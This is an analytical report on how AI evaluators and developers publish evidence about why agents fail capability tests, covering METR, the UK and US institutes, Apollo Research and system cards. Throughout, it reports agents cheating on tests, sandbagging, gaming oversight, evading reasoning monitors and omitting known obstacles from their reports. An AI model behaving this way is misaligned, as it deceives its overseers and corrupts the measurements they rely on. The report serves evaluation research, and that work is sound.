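By 2025 METR was also relying on evidence that transcripts of failed tests don't contain. For its evaluation of GPT-5 that August, it had an AI model review GPT-5's reasoning. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2025), the review helped establish that GPT-5 was unlikely to be holding back on purpose and caught many cases of cheating. OpenAI also answered an "assurance checklist", and its answers made METR more confident that the test results weren't misleading. Readers have to trust those answers, and OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve METR's report.

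In November 2025, METR evaluated GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, a successor to GPT-5 aimed at programming, and estimated its time horizon at 2 hours 42 minutes, with a range from 1 hour 15 minutes to 5 hours 50 minutes. METR had already concluded that small advances on GPT-5 were unlikely to be dangerous, and it judged the new model to be a small advance. If both judgments are right, the reasons for individual failures matter less.

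GPT-5.6 Sol was harder to assess. When METR tested it in June 2026, it cheated more often than any other public model METR had run with the same basic scaffold. METR counts a run as cheating if the agent exploits a bug in the test or uses a method that the task forbids. METR's report describes two examples in a single sentence. In the first, the agent's intermediate submissions contained hidden code that revealed information about the tests it would face. In the second, the agent extracted hidden source code that spelled out the expected answer.

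METR counted runs with cheating as failures and then as successes, and got very different results. It also tried discarding those runs, which gave an estimate of 71 hours with a confidence interval from 13 to 11,400 hours, because several of the most informative long tasks then had no data. An agent that cheats on a task hasn't shown whether it could have done the task honestly, and none of the three methods supplies that information. METR doesn't consider any of the estimates a robust measurement.

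Even so, METR concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol wouldn't make fully automated AI research possible. It based this on other benchmark scores that OpenAI shared and on the long-term trend in AI abilities, which suggested that the model wasn't far ahead of others. The report doesn't include transcripts, a count of failures by cause, or the number of runs in which the agent cheated. METR says that the prompts in the scaffold and the wording of a task can affect how often a model cheats, so readers would need to see both to judge whether a different set-up would have produced usable results.

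METR (2026) reached a similar conclusion about Claude Mythos 5.2 in November. It found the model a substantial step above Claude Fable 5.1 on tasks whose results are easy to verify. The main evidence was the model's strong performance on one task, training a small language model as fast as possible on a limited budget, along with a questionnaire and an interview with an Anthropic researcher. METR was uncertain but thought it unlikely that the model could fully automate AI research and development. Anthropic could review and edit the summary before METR approved it. METR's fuller assessment of Anthropic that month drew on much more internal information, but METR could publish only part of it.

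### Tasks that are hard to grade

METR examined the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). One of its conclusions was that agents inside these companies couldn't have set up a secret operation of their own that would survive a serious attempt to stop it. This inability claim depends partly on what the agents were bad at, and agents now seem to be weakest where success is expensive or hard to verify. For example, an automatic grader can tell whether a program runs faster, but a person has to judge whether a research plan is good.

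METR's *Progress Report* (2026) reports that agents completed projects that would take human experts days or weeks when progress was easy to verify, as in rewriting software, finding vulnerabilities or making code faster. They were significantly weaker at strategic judgment, stealth and anticipating what an adversary would do.

METR lists the types of evidence it used. These include six benchmarks, four of them its own, and eight open-ended challenges, ranging from hacking METR's own infrastructure to working out how to imitate sunlight. METR also used information from the companies, public reports of how AI performs in practice and "noteworthy absences of evidence". The *Progress Report* supports the finding about strengths with the example that agents can recreate complex programs without seeing the original code, which would take people weeks. It has no comparable example for the weaknesses,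 and the executive summary of the main report has no figures for them. The main report has about eleven pages on capabilities, but eight challenges are a small sample for a claim about something as broad as strategic judgment, and an absence of evidence is weaker support if few people have looked.

METR has since added more tasks that require judgment. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) published its latest results on 20 November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, whose full title also describes these capabilities as "getting harder to measure". In one task, models designed new AI evaluations, which METR researchers then scored. In another, models graded philosophical arguments. METR staff found none of the AI-designed evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026),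 which summarises coverage by MIT Technology Review. Models also did worse than people at grading the arguments.

When an agent doesn't find the hidden string in a hacking exercise, everyone agrees that it failed, and the only dispute is about why. But readers may doubt that an agent failed at all if the evidence is that a researcher found the evaluation it designed useless. The transcript won't settle this, so readers would need to see the design, the researcher's objections to it, and preferably the scores that human designs received from people who didn't know which were which.

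### Methods without prompts

Evaluators can also publish how they analysed their transcripts, which lets readers check some of the work without seeing the transcripts. METR partly did this in August 2026, after OpenAI agents hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, during a hacking test. For its *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), METR had about 1,300 extremely long transcripts and more than 70,000 messages and files the agents had exchanged. Its staff used AI agents for much of the reading, and they describe these agents as often unreliable.

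The report quotes up to thirty passages of the agents' raw reasoning and paraphrases others, marking the paraphrases with curly brackets. It includes an appendix on methodology. But Ajeya Cotra, one of the investigators, acknowledges in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) that METR didn't share its prompts or code.

The missing prompts contain the definitions that the AI readers applied, and a wider or narrower definition can change what gets counted, as it did with refusals. People reading METR's report can see roughly how it classified messages, but they can't run the same instructions on other data to check how often they lead to misclassification.

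Cotra nevertheless wants evaluators to publish as much of their evidence as they can. Outsiders have to trust that an evaluator isn't lying, but Cotra thinks they shouldn't also have to trust its judgment on difficult scientific questions. If evaluators published only a verdict, nobody could tell a thorough investigation from a sloppy one, and developers could safely hire the friendliest evaluator. Cotra thinks the Hugging Face report came fairly close to the ideal and that a careful reader's interpretation is "about as good as mine". That seems fair for the passages METR quotes, but less so for the statistics, which depend on AI labels that readers can't reproduce.

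### Excerpts from Apollo Research and logs from a leaderboard

Apollo Research, a lab that tests whether models deceive people, has relied heavily on excerpts. Its best-known paper, *Frontier Models are Capable of In-context Scheming* (2024), includes a test for sandbagging, which means deliberately underperforming. Models took an arithmetic test after reading in a document that a high score would lead to the removal of their arithmetic ability. Some, including Claude 3.5 Sonnet, sandbagged, and Apollo published passages in which models reasoned about doing so. It also posted hand-picked transcripts.

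Excerpts are suitable evidence for that paper because its title claims only that models are capable of scheming. They would be much weaker evidence for METR's claim that agents lack strategic judgment. When a developer's document includes Apollo's work, it may have little room even for excerpts. The contents page of OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) lists both Apollo's evaluation and the next chapter as starting on page 43.

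The Holistic Agent Leaderboard, a project led by Princeton researchers, releases far more. Its 2025 paper covered 21,730 runs by agents built on nine models, across nine benchmarks in areas such as coding, web browsing and customer service. The team released all the logs, about 2.5 billion tokens of text. It used AI models to search them and found agents looking up a benchmark's answers online instead of solving the task. Readers can look for those runs in the released logs. Kapoor and Kirgis, whose arguments for reading transcripts appeared earlier, both worked on the project.

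To prevent contamination, the team encrypts the logs before uploading them and provides a tool to decrypt them. Web scrapers collecting training data will get only unreadable text, while researchers can easily open the files. This guards against accidental training, but a developer who wanted to train on the logs could decrypt them just as easily. METR withholds most of its tasks partly to stop deliberate training as well.

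The leaderboard also risks less by releasing its logs. Most of its benchmarks were already public, and a log of an agent booking a flight doesn't teach anyone how to carry out a cyberattack. An evaluator with private hacking tasks would risk more by releasing its logs, and encrypting them wouldn't change that if the decryption key were public.

| Report | Date | Level of detail | Failures counted by cause? | Can readers open transcripts? |
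|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR on GPT-4o | August 2024 | Failure labels, a repair experiment and long excerpts | Yes, for 152 failed runs | Excerpts only |
| Apollo Research on scheming | December 2024 | Rates of each behaviour and excerpts | No, it counts deceptive behaviour | A hand-picked selection |
| Kwa and colleagues on time horizons | March 2025 | Failure labels, excerpts and some full transcripts | Yes, for 63 failed runs | Some, from public tasks |
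| Holistic Agent Leaderboard | October 2025 | Scores and full logs | For some benchmarks | Yes, after decrypting them |
| METR's results page | Updated during 2026 | Success rates by task, with raw data and code | No | No |
| METR on GPT-5.6 Sol | June 2026 | Three estimates and two short examples of cheating | No | No |
| METR on the Hugging Face incident | August 2026 | Quoted and paraphrased reasoning, with a methodology appendix | Not a capability test | No |

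## What do government institutes publish?

In 2025, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) described in detail what its staff found in the 6,390 hacking runs mentioned earlier, but it published short excerpts instead of the transcripts.

### Inside 6,390 hacking runs

Each of the nine models made ten attempts at every exercise. An attempt ended when the agent submitted the hidden string, filled its context window (the amount of text a model can take in at once) or used 2.5 million tokens. Agents could submit unlimited guesses. The newest model from each of the two developers solved 55% of the exercises at least once.

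Staff began by reading a sample of failed transcripts from ten exercises, looking for signs of bugs or signs that agents could have done better. They then measured transcript length, message types and the agents' choice of tools, and searched for telltale phrases. They also had GPT-4.1 check individual messages for statements such as claims that the task was impossible. They did this for only ten solved and ten unsolved exercises, and they spot-checked GPT-4.1's answers without measuring its error rate. Scanning ten failed transcripts from each model cost about £300. At that price, scanning all 6,390 would have cost about £21,000.

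The worst problem was with a model AISI calls B4. About 30% of its transcripts ran to roughly 800 messages, and 95% of the agent's messages in them were versions of "I'm sorry, but I can't comply with that". B4 usually sent this through the tool for submitting answers, which it used 60,000 times in 710 attempts. AISI concluded that it couldn't say whether B4 could solve exercises it had never attempted.

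The refusal and policy-filter rates given earlier come from the AI Security Institute's short summary of the study, which omits B4's refusals. In the full study, both rates are for one model, B5.

| Problem | What AISI found |
|---|---|
| Refusal | A stock refusal phrase in 30% of B4's transcripts and 10% of B5's |
| Policy warning from the developer | In 31% of B5's transcripts |
| Not using the tools | B1, B2 and B3 called a tool in fewer than 75% of their messages |
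| Hardly any reasoning | A3 and A4 used few reasoning tokens, although AISI had set reasoning to "high" |
| Early stopping | On ten unsolved exercises, 20–60% of messages from B1, B2 and B3 called the task impossible, asked for more information or told the user what to do |

Some of these figures are shares of transcripts and others are shares of messages, so readers can't add them up or recalculate a pass rate that excludes spurious failures. For example, the early-stopping figure doesn't show how many runs ended because the agent quit. One B2 agent ended its run with "Thank you for your participation, and goodbye!", but it might have made no progress even if it had continued for another million tokens.

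The small scan could also be misleading. It found almost no refusals from B5, perhaps because B5 refused in other exercises, or because each refusal took only a message or two. AISI also didn't fix the problems and rerun the exercises, as METR did with ten of GPT-4o's failures. AISI says it's unclear whether the models would have solved more exercises if it had, though it thinks B4 might have done much better.

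AISI withheld the agent's system prompt, the standing instructions at the start of each run, because publishing it posed "a small risk" to the validity of future tests. It did say that the prompt is 144 words long, lists the tools, and tells the agent to be rigorous, creative and tenacious. It also wrote two imitation task prompts to show what the real ones look like, and blacked out the names of target systems in its excerpts. AISI published in full the instructions that told GPT-4.1, its AI reader, what to look for, which METR didn't do for its Hugging Face investigation.

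AISI also withheld the models' names, so anyone assessing a particular model can't tell whether B4's refusals affected a published score. The study is good evidence that pass rates can be badly wrong, but readers can't use it to correct a particular model's pass rate.

### How far an agent got

AISI says pass rates are the main statistic in its pre-deployment reports, which cover tests it runs before a developer releases a model. For long attacks, it publishes how many steps the agent completed, which is more informative than a pass rate.

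AISI tests agents on cyber ranges, simulated networks where they have to carry out a whole attack. One range, "The Last Ones", imitates a company's network with about 20 machines. The attack has 32 steps, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to complete it. In July 2026, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* compared models on this range. Open-weight models are ones whose parameters anyone can download and run. AISI plotted the average number of steps each model completed against the tokens it used, over ten runs of up to 100 million tokens, and marked named milestones along the attack.

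GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, kept pace with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 until step 11 and then stalled. This shows roughly how far GLM-5.2 was from completing the attack, which a pass rate of zero wouldn't, and AISI can report it without publishing any commands. But AISI says the curves alone can't show whether an agent stalled because it lacked the hacking skill for the next step or because it couldn't keep a long plan going. The difference matters for safety because a better scaffold might help an agent that loses track of its plan, while missing skills would probably take more training. The transcripts might show which it was, but AISI published no excerpts or failure labels from these runs.

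AISI did publish some information about spurious failures. On a separate set of 70 short hacking tasks, DeepSeek V4-Pro sometimes refused, mainly when asked to reverse-engineer programs, and AISI got round this by retrying a few times. AISI also made no special effort to maximise the open-weight models' performance, and says its results probably underestimate them slightly.

Later that month, AISI and its US counterpart, CAISI, tested Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot. Their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that Kimi K3 reached step 17 of "The Last Ones" on average, compared with 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the strongest US models. Kimi K3 completed the attack in one of its ten runs, which the average alone doesn't show. The other nine runs must therefore have averaged only about 15 steps.

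That one successful run shows that Kimi K3 can do it, but with only ten runs, the true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 2% to 40%. The institutes concluded that Kimi K3 can attack small, weakly defended company networks by itself if someone directs it and gives it initial access. They also say that the range is easier than a real network, because nobody defends it, setting off alarms has no consequences, and its designers included a way through. An agent that really tries and still fails there would be even less likely to succeed against a well-defended company.

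The institutes also broke down results from ExploitBench, which gives an agent 41 real vulnerabilities in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser, and awards partial credit for each stage of an attack. Kimi K3 scored 32% but never reached the most serious stage, running code of its choosing on the target. The strongest models reached that stage for 20 of the 41 vulnerabilities on average. The 32% score alone doesn't show where Kimi K3 stopped, but the published chart does, because it counts how many tasks reached each stage. The chart again doesn't explain why the agents stopped there.

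### Cheating in the US institute's logs

CAISI's work on cheating gives more detail about individual runs. *Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations* (Hamin and Edelman, December 2025) names the models and prints excerpts. Hamin and Edelman count a run as cheating if the agent exploits a gap between what a task is meant to measure and how the evaluators built it, in a way that makes the measurement invalid. In some runs the agent found information that gave away the solution, and in others it satisfied the automatic grader without doing the task.

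CAISI's *Using transcript review tools to find cheating at scale* (2025) describes giving each transcript to several AI reviewers, along with the original score, the intended solution and examples of what did and didn't count as cheating. Each reviewer rated its confidence from 1 to 10, and CAISI reported cases with an average rating of at least 5. People then checked every case of successful cheating.

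| Test | What agents did | Share of runs that succeeded by cheating (lower bound) |
|---|---|---|
| Cybench (hacking exercises) | Looked up solutions online | 0.3% |
| SWE-bench Verified (software repairs) | Looked up a later version of the code | 0.1% |
| SWE-bench Verified | Satisfied the tests without properly fixing the fault | 0.2% |
| CVE-Bench, internal version (known vulnerabilities) | Crashed the server without using the intended vulnerability | 4.8% |

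These rates combine several models, which can hide large differences between them. On SWE-bench Verified, CAISI ran five models once on each of 498 tasks. All five cases of gaming the tests came from OpenAI's o4-mini, so its rate was about 1%, five times the combined figure. Readers can calculate this because CAISI published the number of tasks and the cases for each model.

The excerpts show what the agents did in enough detail for readers to judge whether they cheated. In one, the agent is supposed to fix a bug that makes a check in the program fail, but it disables the check instead. In another, GPT-4o is supposed to use a particular vulnerability to send a server into an endless loop, but it floods the server with random data until the server stops responding. Most readers would probably agree that the first isn't a repair. The second is more debatable, since it would achieve the goal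 of a real attacker who wanted the server offline.

CAISI also describes failed attempts to cheat, which give some evidence about why agents fail. All 14 models in its Cybench chart tried to guess the hidden string on at least one exercise, some on most of their attempts, and none guessed right. Agents also edited their own copy of a target's code, apparently to weaken the real target, and changed tests that the grader would restore before marking. The charts don't show whether an agent guessed as a last resort or instead of making a serious attempt, and only the latter would suggest that the agent could have done better.

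Several of the problems were CAISI's own mistakes. Its instructions hadn't told agents to use the specified vulnerability on CVE-Bench or forbidden them to look up Cybench solutions. CAISI's *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating* prints some of the old instructions next to the new ones. It also explains that coding tests now run offline, while hacking tests allow internet access only for installing software and visiting approved websites. These details can help other evaluators fix their tests and get more accurate scores, but they seem unlikely to make an agent better at hacking.

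AISI seems to have since published cheating rates for named models as well. ThreatCluster's *AI Models Caught Cheating in Cybersecurity Evaluations* (2026), a digest of press coverage, reports that the UK institute found rates of 14.1% for GPT-5.4 and 7.8% for Claude Mythos Preview. The digest doesn't give the denominator for these rates, so they can't be reliably compared with CAISI's figures, which count only successful cheating.

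### Chinese models and American ones

CAISI's evaluations of Chinese models contain many more scores but much less detail about individual runs. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) has 21 pages of results on capabilities, security and safeguards, but no excerpts from runs or failure labels. GLM-5.2 scored 21.4% on ExploitBench, compared with 57.2% for Anthropic's Mythos Preview and 40.7% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5.

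Readers can still rule out some spurious causes for the lower score. CAISI ran GLM-5.2 on its own servers with the settings that Z.ai recommends, and reproduced two of Z.ai's published results to check that nothing was misconfigured. In a separate test on ten ExploitBench tasks, GLM-5.2 never refused. CAISI also describes the scaffold and gives the limit of 300 messages per task. But readers can't see how the failed attempts ended, so they can't tell whether GLM-5.2 was still making progress when it reached the limit.

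The set-up can affect scores. According to the appendix, CAISI used a prompt from Z.ai for its mathematics tests, and scores were 5–10% lower without it. CAISI also says that its scores on SWE-bench Verified tend to be lower than other evaluators', probably because of differences in prompts, scaffolds and token budgets. Two weeks after the assessment, UK AISI and CAISI published a joint report on Kimi K3 that gave GLM-5.2 a score of 24% on ExploitBench. This is well outside the margin of error on the earlier score of 21.4%, and the report doesn't explain the change.

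The assessment of GLM-5.2 is about equally detailed on US and Chinese capabilities, since it names the US models alongside GLM-5.2 and gives a score for each test. The text of the joint report has less detail on the US models, which it presents only as an unnamed group with an average. The excerpts in the cheating study give more detail on US models. All five come from OpenAI or Anthropic models, and Chinese models appear only in the charts.

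The larger difference is that outsiders can check the results for GLM-5.2 but not CAISI's results for the US models. Anyone with enough computing power can download GLM-5.2, run it on ExploitBench, which is public, and read the transcripts. CAISI tested Mythos Preview, Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 with some of their safeguards switched off, so that refusals wouldn't hide what they could do, and the public versions have those safeguards on. Published transcripts would therefore be most useful for the US models.

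The two institutes can partly check each other's results. AISI tested GLM-5.2 on its own short hacking tasks and, like CAISI, found it about as capable as Claude Opus 4.6. A single faulty test is therefore less likely to explain the result, but both institutes run their tests with the same software, so a fault in it could affect both results.

CAISI isn't a neutral party in comparisons between countries, so some readers may want stronger evidence. Its mandate includes assessing "adversary" systems and promoting US dominance in international standards, according to NIST's page *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, which uses CAISI's new name. The mandate also includes making voluntary agreements with developers, which can give CAISI evidence that the public never sees. CAISI reproduced two of Z.ai's own results, which is reassuring, but neither was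 from a hacking test.

### Reasons for keeping material back

CAISI says that an evaluator might be unable to share transcripts because of commercial secrecy or because the test tasks are private. It also suggests that test developers could share written solutions only on request, because the solutions might otherwise end up in training data or an agent might find them online during a test. Like CAISI, AISI wants to keep its tests usable, which is why it withholds its system prompt. Neither institute says that it withholds accounts of failures because the accounts would help developers fix the failures.

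CAISI encourages evaluators to share transcripts, and its own experience supports this. It had been running SWE-bench Verified with internet access, and learned only from transcripts others had posted that they ran it without access. The benchmark's official leaderboard also publishes transcripts. When someone discovered that agents could find the answers in a project's version history, outsiders went back through those transcripts to see how much this had affected the results, which they couldn't have done with scores alone.

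CAISI suggests that evaluators with private tasks release the transcripts for a representative sample and keep the rest for future tests. If they can't, it suggests publishing the test settings and explaining how staff reviewed the transcripts. CAISI's assessment of GLM-5.2 gives the settings in detail but no cheating rate. AISI recommends that evaluators report their checks for faulty data alongside their results. Its comparison of open-weight models mentions refusals but doesn't report how often tools failed or agents gave up.

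### Tools for reading transcripts

Both institutes run evaluations in Inspect, an open-source platform built by AISI that stores a transcript of each run in a standard format. AISI's *A pipeline for transcript analysis using Inspect Scout* introduces a companion tool that can search thousands of transcripts at once. An analyst writes a scanner, which takes part of a transcript and returns a result such as "refused" or "did not refuse". Some scanners use an AI model, but others only match text. One of these text-matching scanners lists every command an agent tried that the system couldn't find, which can reveal missing software. A similar scanner for timeouts would have caught the sixty-second cutoff in the invented run.

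Dubois and colleagues describe a seven-step method for building a scanner that others can check. Contributors include staff from AISI, CAISI and METR, and CAISI says several of the practices came from its work on cheating. Analysts first decide what they want to know, then collect the transcripts in a database, leaving out incomplete runs. They read some of the transcripts and turn the general question into one with visible signs. "Why did the agent fail?" might become "Did it fail because a tool was missing?", and an error message would be a sign of that. Next, they write the scanner and compare its answers with labels from people, who ideally haven't seen those answers. If the scanner reports only the cases it finds, people also need to check some of the other transcripts to learn what it misses. Analysts use the results only after these checks, for example to rerun the tests in which agents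 refused.

The scanner is a file containing the exact definitions and instructions, so a colleague can rerun it on the same transcripts months later, or change one definition and see how the count changes. An AI-based scanner may give slightly different answers each time, and Dubois and colleagues list the size of that variation as an open question. They print their refusal scanner in full, so outsiders can try it on their own transcripts, but outsiders would need the institutes' transcripts to check AISI's or CAISI's counts.

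## What do developers' system cards and risk reports say about failures?

Developers know more about their agents' failures than anyone else. They have every transcript, and they can read the raw reasoning, run a model with its safeguards off and watch their own staff use it for real work. But their public documents mostly reduce this to scores and a verdict on whether the model has reached a threshold in the developer's safety policy.

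OpenAI's policy, the Preparedness Framework, has levels called High and Critical. Google defines each of its "Critical Capability Levels" as the minimum set of abilities a model would need to cause severe harm in a particular way. A developer that places a model below one of these levels is making an inability claim.

A developer's claim that its models fall below a risk threshold may not hold for newer models a few months later. In July 2026, OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) rated its new models High for hacking and below High for "AI self-improvement", its term for automating AI research. In November, OpenAI rated GPT-6.2 Astra Critical for hacking and High for self-improvement, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026).

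### Hacking scores

In August 2026, after a few days of test results from a model called Astra, OpenAI stopped claiming that its models lacked critical hacking abilities. It announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it "cannot rule out critical cyber capabilities". OpenAI could meet that standard without seeing Astra break into a well-protected system, as long as it was no longer confident that Astra would fail. In the GPT-6 Astra system card, published on 3 September, OpenAI went further and said the model could find unknown security flaws and exploit them across many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step.

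The scores still reflect many failures. noze's *GPT-6 Astra*, a company blog post, lists 100% on ExploitBench, 42.4% on ExploitGym and 88% on SRE-Bench, where the agent has to figure out how a program works without its source code.

Astra solved 88% of the SRE-Bench tasks on the first attempt and 99.2% within four, so it recovered about 93% of its first-attempt failures. GPT-5.6 Sol improved only from 55.9% to 68.7%, recovering about 29%. Scores for repeated attempts can therefore provide some information about causes without revealing how to fix anything. Most of Astra's first failures didn't come from a lasting lack of ability. Sol's are harder to interpret, because an agent that fails four times may lack the skill or keep refusing, or the task may be broken.

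Astra also scored 39% on a version of ExploitBench that noze labels "June-August 2026", far below its 100% on the main version. If the label refers to vulnerabilities from those months, those vulnerabilities may be harder. Contamination may also have inflated the 100%. Readers can't tell from the two scores which explanation is right.

noze reports that OpenAI measured the highest hacking scores without the safeguards that it uses in production, such as classifiers that detect harmful requests. Readers can therefore rule out those safeguards as a cause of the remaining failures, although Astra's own training may still have led it to refuse. Few outsiders can repeat the measurements, because OpenAI planned to limit the most advanced hacking functions to a group of testers at first.

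Anthropic releases the same model in two forms, Mythos and Fable, and Fable has extra safeguards that stop it from doing certain biology and cybersecurity tasks. Evaluators who ran both on the same exercises could estimate how many of Fable's failures the safeguards cause. For example, if Mythos solved 60 of 100 exercises and Fable solved 25, the safeguards would explain roughly 35 of Fable's 75 failures.

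Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* reports Fable's scores with safeguards on unless it notes otherwise. Those scores are useful to customers, who will use the model in that form, but on a hacking test they don't separate tasks the model couldn't do from requests the safeguards blocked. noze lists Fable 5.1 at 30.4% on ExploitGym, 12 points behind GPT-6 Astra. A reader who doesn't know whether the safeguards were on can't tell whether Fable is worse at hacking than Astra.

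Google was still claiming that Gemini 3.1 Pro, a predecessor of Gemini 4, could not hack at a critical level. According to ConductAtlas' *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card*, a summary of Google's document, the model had reached Google's "alert threshold" for hacking but not the critical level. The causes of failures matter a lot for such a model, because a few broken tests could make it appear to be below the critical level when it isn't.

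Some developers have published no such tests. In July 2025, *Indicator Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, by the nonprofit Future of Life Institute, compared what companies disclosed about biological and chemical tests. It found a high level of detail for Anthropic's Claude 4 Opus, a moderate level for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and nothing for the Chinese model DeepSeek R1. The comparison is more than a year old, and the details it counted were the number of tests and the scores of people and other models, not explanations of failures. For hacking, the UK and US institutes' tests of Chinese models provide some of the missing information.

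### When a safeguard looks like inability

In June 2026, Anthropic introduced a safeguard that, unlike most refusals, would have been hard to spot in a transcript. The first version of its system card for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 described limits on how well Claude would help with frontier AI development, such as building training infrastructure or designing chips. Unlike the safeguards for hacking and biology, these limits would "not be visible to the user". In a passage quoted on the forum Hacker News, Anthropic said it wanted to avoid speeding up the developers most willing to break its terms of service.

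An outside evaluator testing Fable 5 on AI research could therefore have recorded a poor result with no refusal in the transcript, and would naturally have concluded that the model lacked the skill. Even someone with every transcript might have made this mistake, because the poor result was caused by a developer decision that the agent never mentioned.

Anthropic revised the card two days after publishing it. According to a third-party copy of the changelog, Anthropic now describes a safeguard that switches the request to an Opus model, and says that the safeguards for AI development no longer differ in nature from Fable 5's other safeguards. This suggests that users can now tell when the switch happens. An evaluator would need to know when it happens, because some of the failures in such a transcript would come from a different and probably weaker model.

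### Excerpts and corrections

OpenAI added excerpts of the model's reasoning to the GPT-6 Astra card six days after publishing it. Some illustrate "oversight gaming", in which a model reasons about how OpenAI will grade or monitor it and then acts on that reasoning in a way that undermines the test. Others show the model thinking about its grading without committing oversight gaming. Together, they show where OpenAI draws the line between the two. A similar pair of excerpts for a hacking test, one where the model refuses and one where it genuinely tries and fails, would take up little space.

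Readers who have only a system card can't check where its excerpts came from. In April 2026, Anthropic removed a quotation from its card for Claude Mythos Preview the day after publication because the words had come from a different model, Claude Opus 4.6. OpenAI also revised GPT-6 Astra's scores on HealthBench, a medical test, nineteen days after release because it had misconfigured the evaluation. Both companies recorded these corrections in public changelogs, so readers can see what kinds of mistakes get through the developers' own checks.

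Deliberate underperformance, or sandbagging, is harder to correct for. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra can sandbag without being caught when it is pushed to evade its monitors. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes OpenAI's finding that GPT-6.2 Astra is better than GPT-6 Astra at evading monitors of its reasoning in some tests. OpenAI hasn't found that either model sandbags without being pushed, but these results make a low score less reassuring.

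This affects OpenAI's remaining claims that its models lack certain capabilities. OpenAI rates GPT-6.2 Astra at High but not Critical for biological and chemical weapons, and Mowshowitz notes that the model did slightly worse than earlier models on tests for the High level. A small drop could easily be chance, and Mowshowitz's general concern about sandbagging doesn't depend on these scores. OpenAI could help readers interpret the drop by explaining why the model missed questions that earlier models had answered correctly.

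### How often agents finish real research tasks

OpenAI also publishes success rates for work that its researchers give to agents. For tasks that would take a person two to four hours, *Research acceleration* (18 November 2026) estimates that agents finished 46% without human intervention in October, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the rate rose from 13% to 35%.

EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports that between 1 August and 18 October, agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs for problems, but only 25% of the time at writing the code that runs finished models and serves them to users.

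Unlike results on proxy tasks, these figures don't require guessing whether success would carry over to real research. But the other 54% of the two-to-four-hour tasks include some that an agent finished after a person stepped in, so not all of them were failures in the usual sense. Such help is common. An earlier report with the same main title, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (6 September 2026), covers the previous six months, when more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks involved at least one intervention.

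For the September report, OpenAI used an AI classifier to decide whether each task had succeeded, and left out tasks whose outcome was uncertain. If most of those were failures, the published success rates were too high. OpenAI changed its method for the November comparison, so readers can't combine the two sets of figures.

A classifier may also have trouble if it relies on agents' reports on their own work. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) has a section on "blocker deception", and Mowshowitz quotes OpenAI's finding that both GPT-6.2 models were more likely than GPT-6 Astra to omit known obstacles from their reports. An agent that omits an obstacle can make a failure look like a success, and it leaves out the information that would best explain the failure.

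OpenAI breaks the results down by length and type of task, not by the reason an agent failed. An agent might fail at writing serving code because its code is slow, because it can't use the hardware it needs for testing, or because a researcher described the job badly. The last two would be spurious failures, but all three would lower the 25% figure in the same way.

OpenAI's interviews with its researchers come closest to explaining why agents fail. According to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026), the researchers criticised the agents' research judgment and complained about "AI slop". This fits METR's finding that agents are weak at strategic judgment, but it doesn't show how many of the failures poor judgment caused. The weakness may be shrinking. The researchers credited people with the sampled ideas behind GPT-6 Astra, but said OpenAI's coding agent,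 Codex, had helped produce key insights for training GPT-6.2 Astra.

The reason for the improvement is also uncertain, because researchers may have changed which tasks they delegate. Suppose agents succeed at 60% of routine tasks and 10% of difficult ones. If routine tasks rose from 26% to 72% of the total, the overall success rate would double from 23% to 46% without any improvement in the agents. A shift that large seems unlikely, and OpenAI reported in September that researchers were delegating more high-level and longer work, which would tend to lower the rate. Better agents probably explain much of the increase, but readers would need success rates for a fixed set of tasks to know how much.

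### Anthropic's case on automated research

Anthropic made a more explicit claim of inability in its February 2026 risk report, arguing that there was a very low risk of catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6, or any less capable Anthropic model, automating research and development in any field. Its evidence included a survey of its own staff about how they used the model.

METR reviewed this argument in May, with access to some non-public material, and found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. It thought the survey provided little evidence about the overall level of risk because the sample was too small, the answer options were too coarse and the questions were poorly framed. METR had also found in earlier research that people struggle to give well-calibrated answers to surveys like this one. In addition, Anthropic had counted one missing response as a negative answer.

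The small sample is probably a bigger problem than the missing answer, though the missing answer is the most obvious mistake. If a company asks ten randomly chosen employees whether a model could do a junior researcher's job and all ten say no, up to about 26% of all employees could still believe it could, at 95% confidence. If only nine had answered, all saying no, that limit would rise to about 28%. In both cases, the survey measures what employees believe, and they could all be wrong.

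A survey also leaves out most of what the respondents know about failures. An employee may answer "no" after watching the agent misread its own results for a week, but readers see only the "no". Coarse answer options make this worse, because someone who thinks the model is almost good enough gives the same answer as someone who thinks it is far from good enough, so readers can't work out a safety margin. METR recommended a larger survey with finer answer options and different framing, along with other evidence that would give earlier warning of progress.

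METR also found that Anthropic had considered the danger from a model that fully automates research, but not that a model could speed up AI research substantially before reaching that point. Showing that a model can't replace a researcher therefore doesn't rule out the risk from faster AI research.

METR still agreed that the risk from Opus 4.6 was very low, but said it would probably have disagreed based on the report's evidence alone. After the model's release, METR's own evaluations had suggested that the model couldn't do research in key fields, and nobody had publicly reported it automating one. The lack of such reports is fairly good evidence when many people can use a model, but it would be much weaker if only a few approved organisations could.

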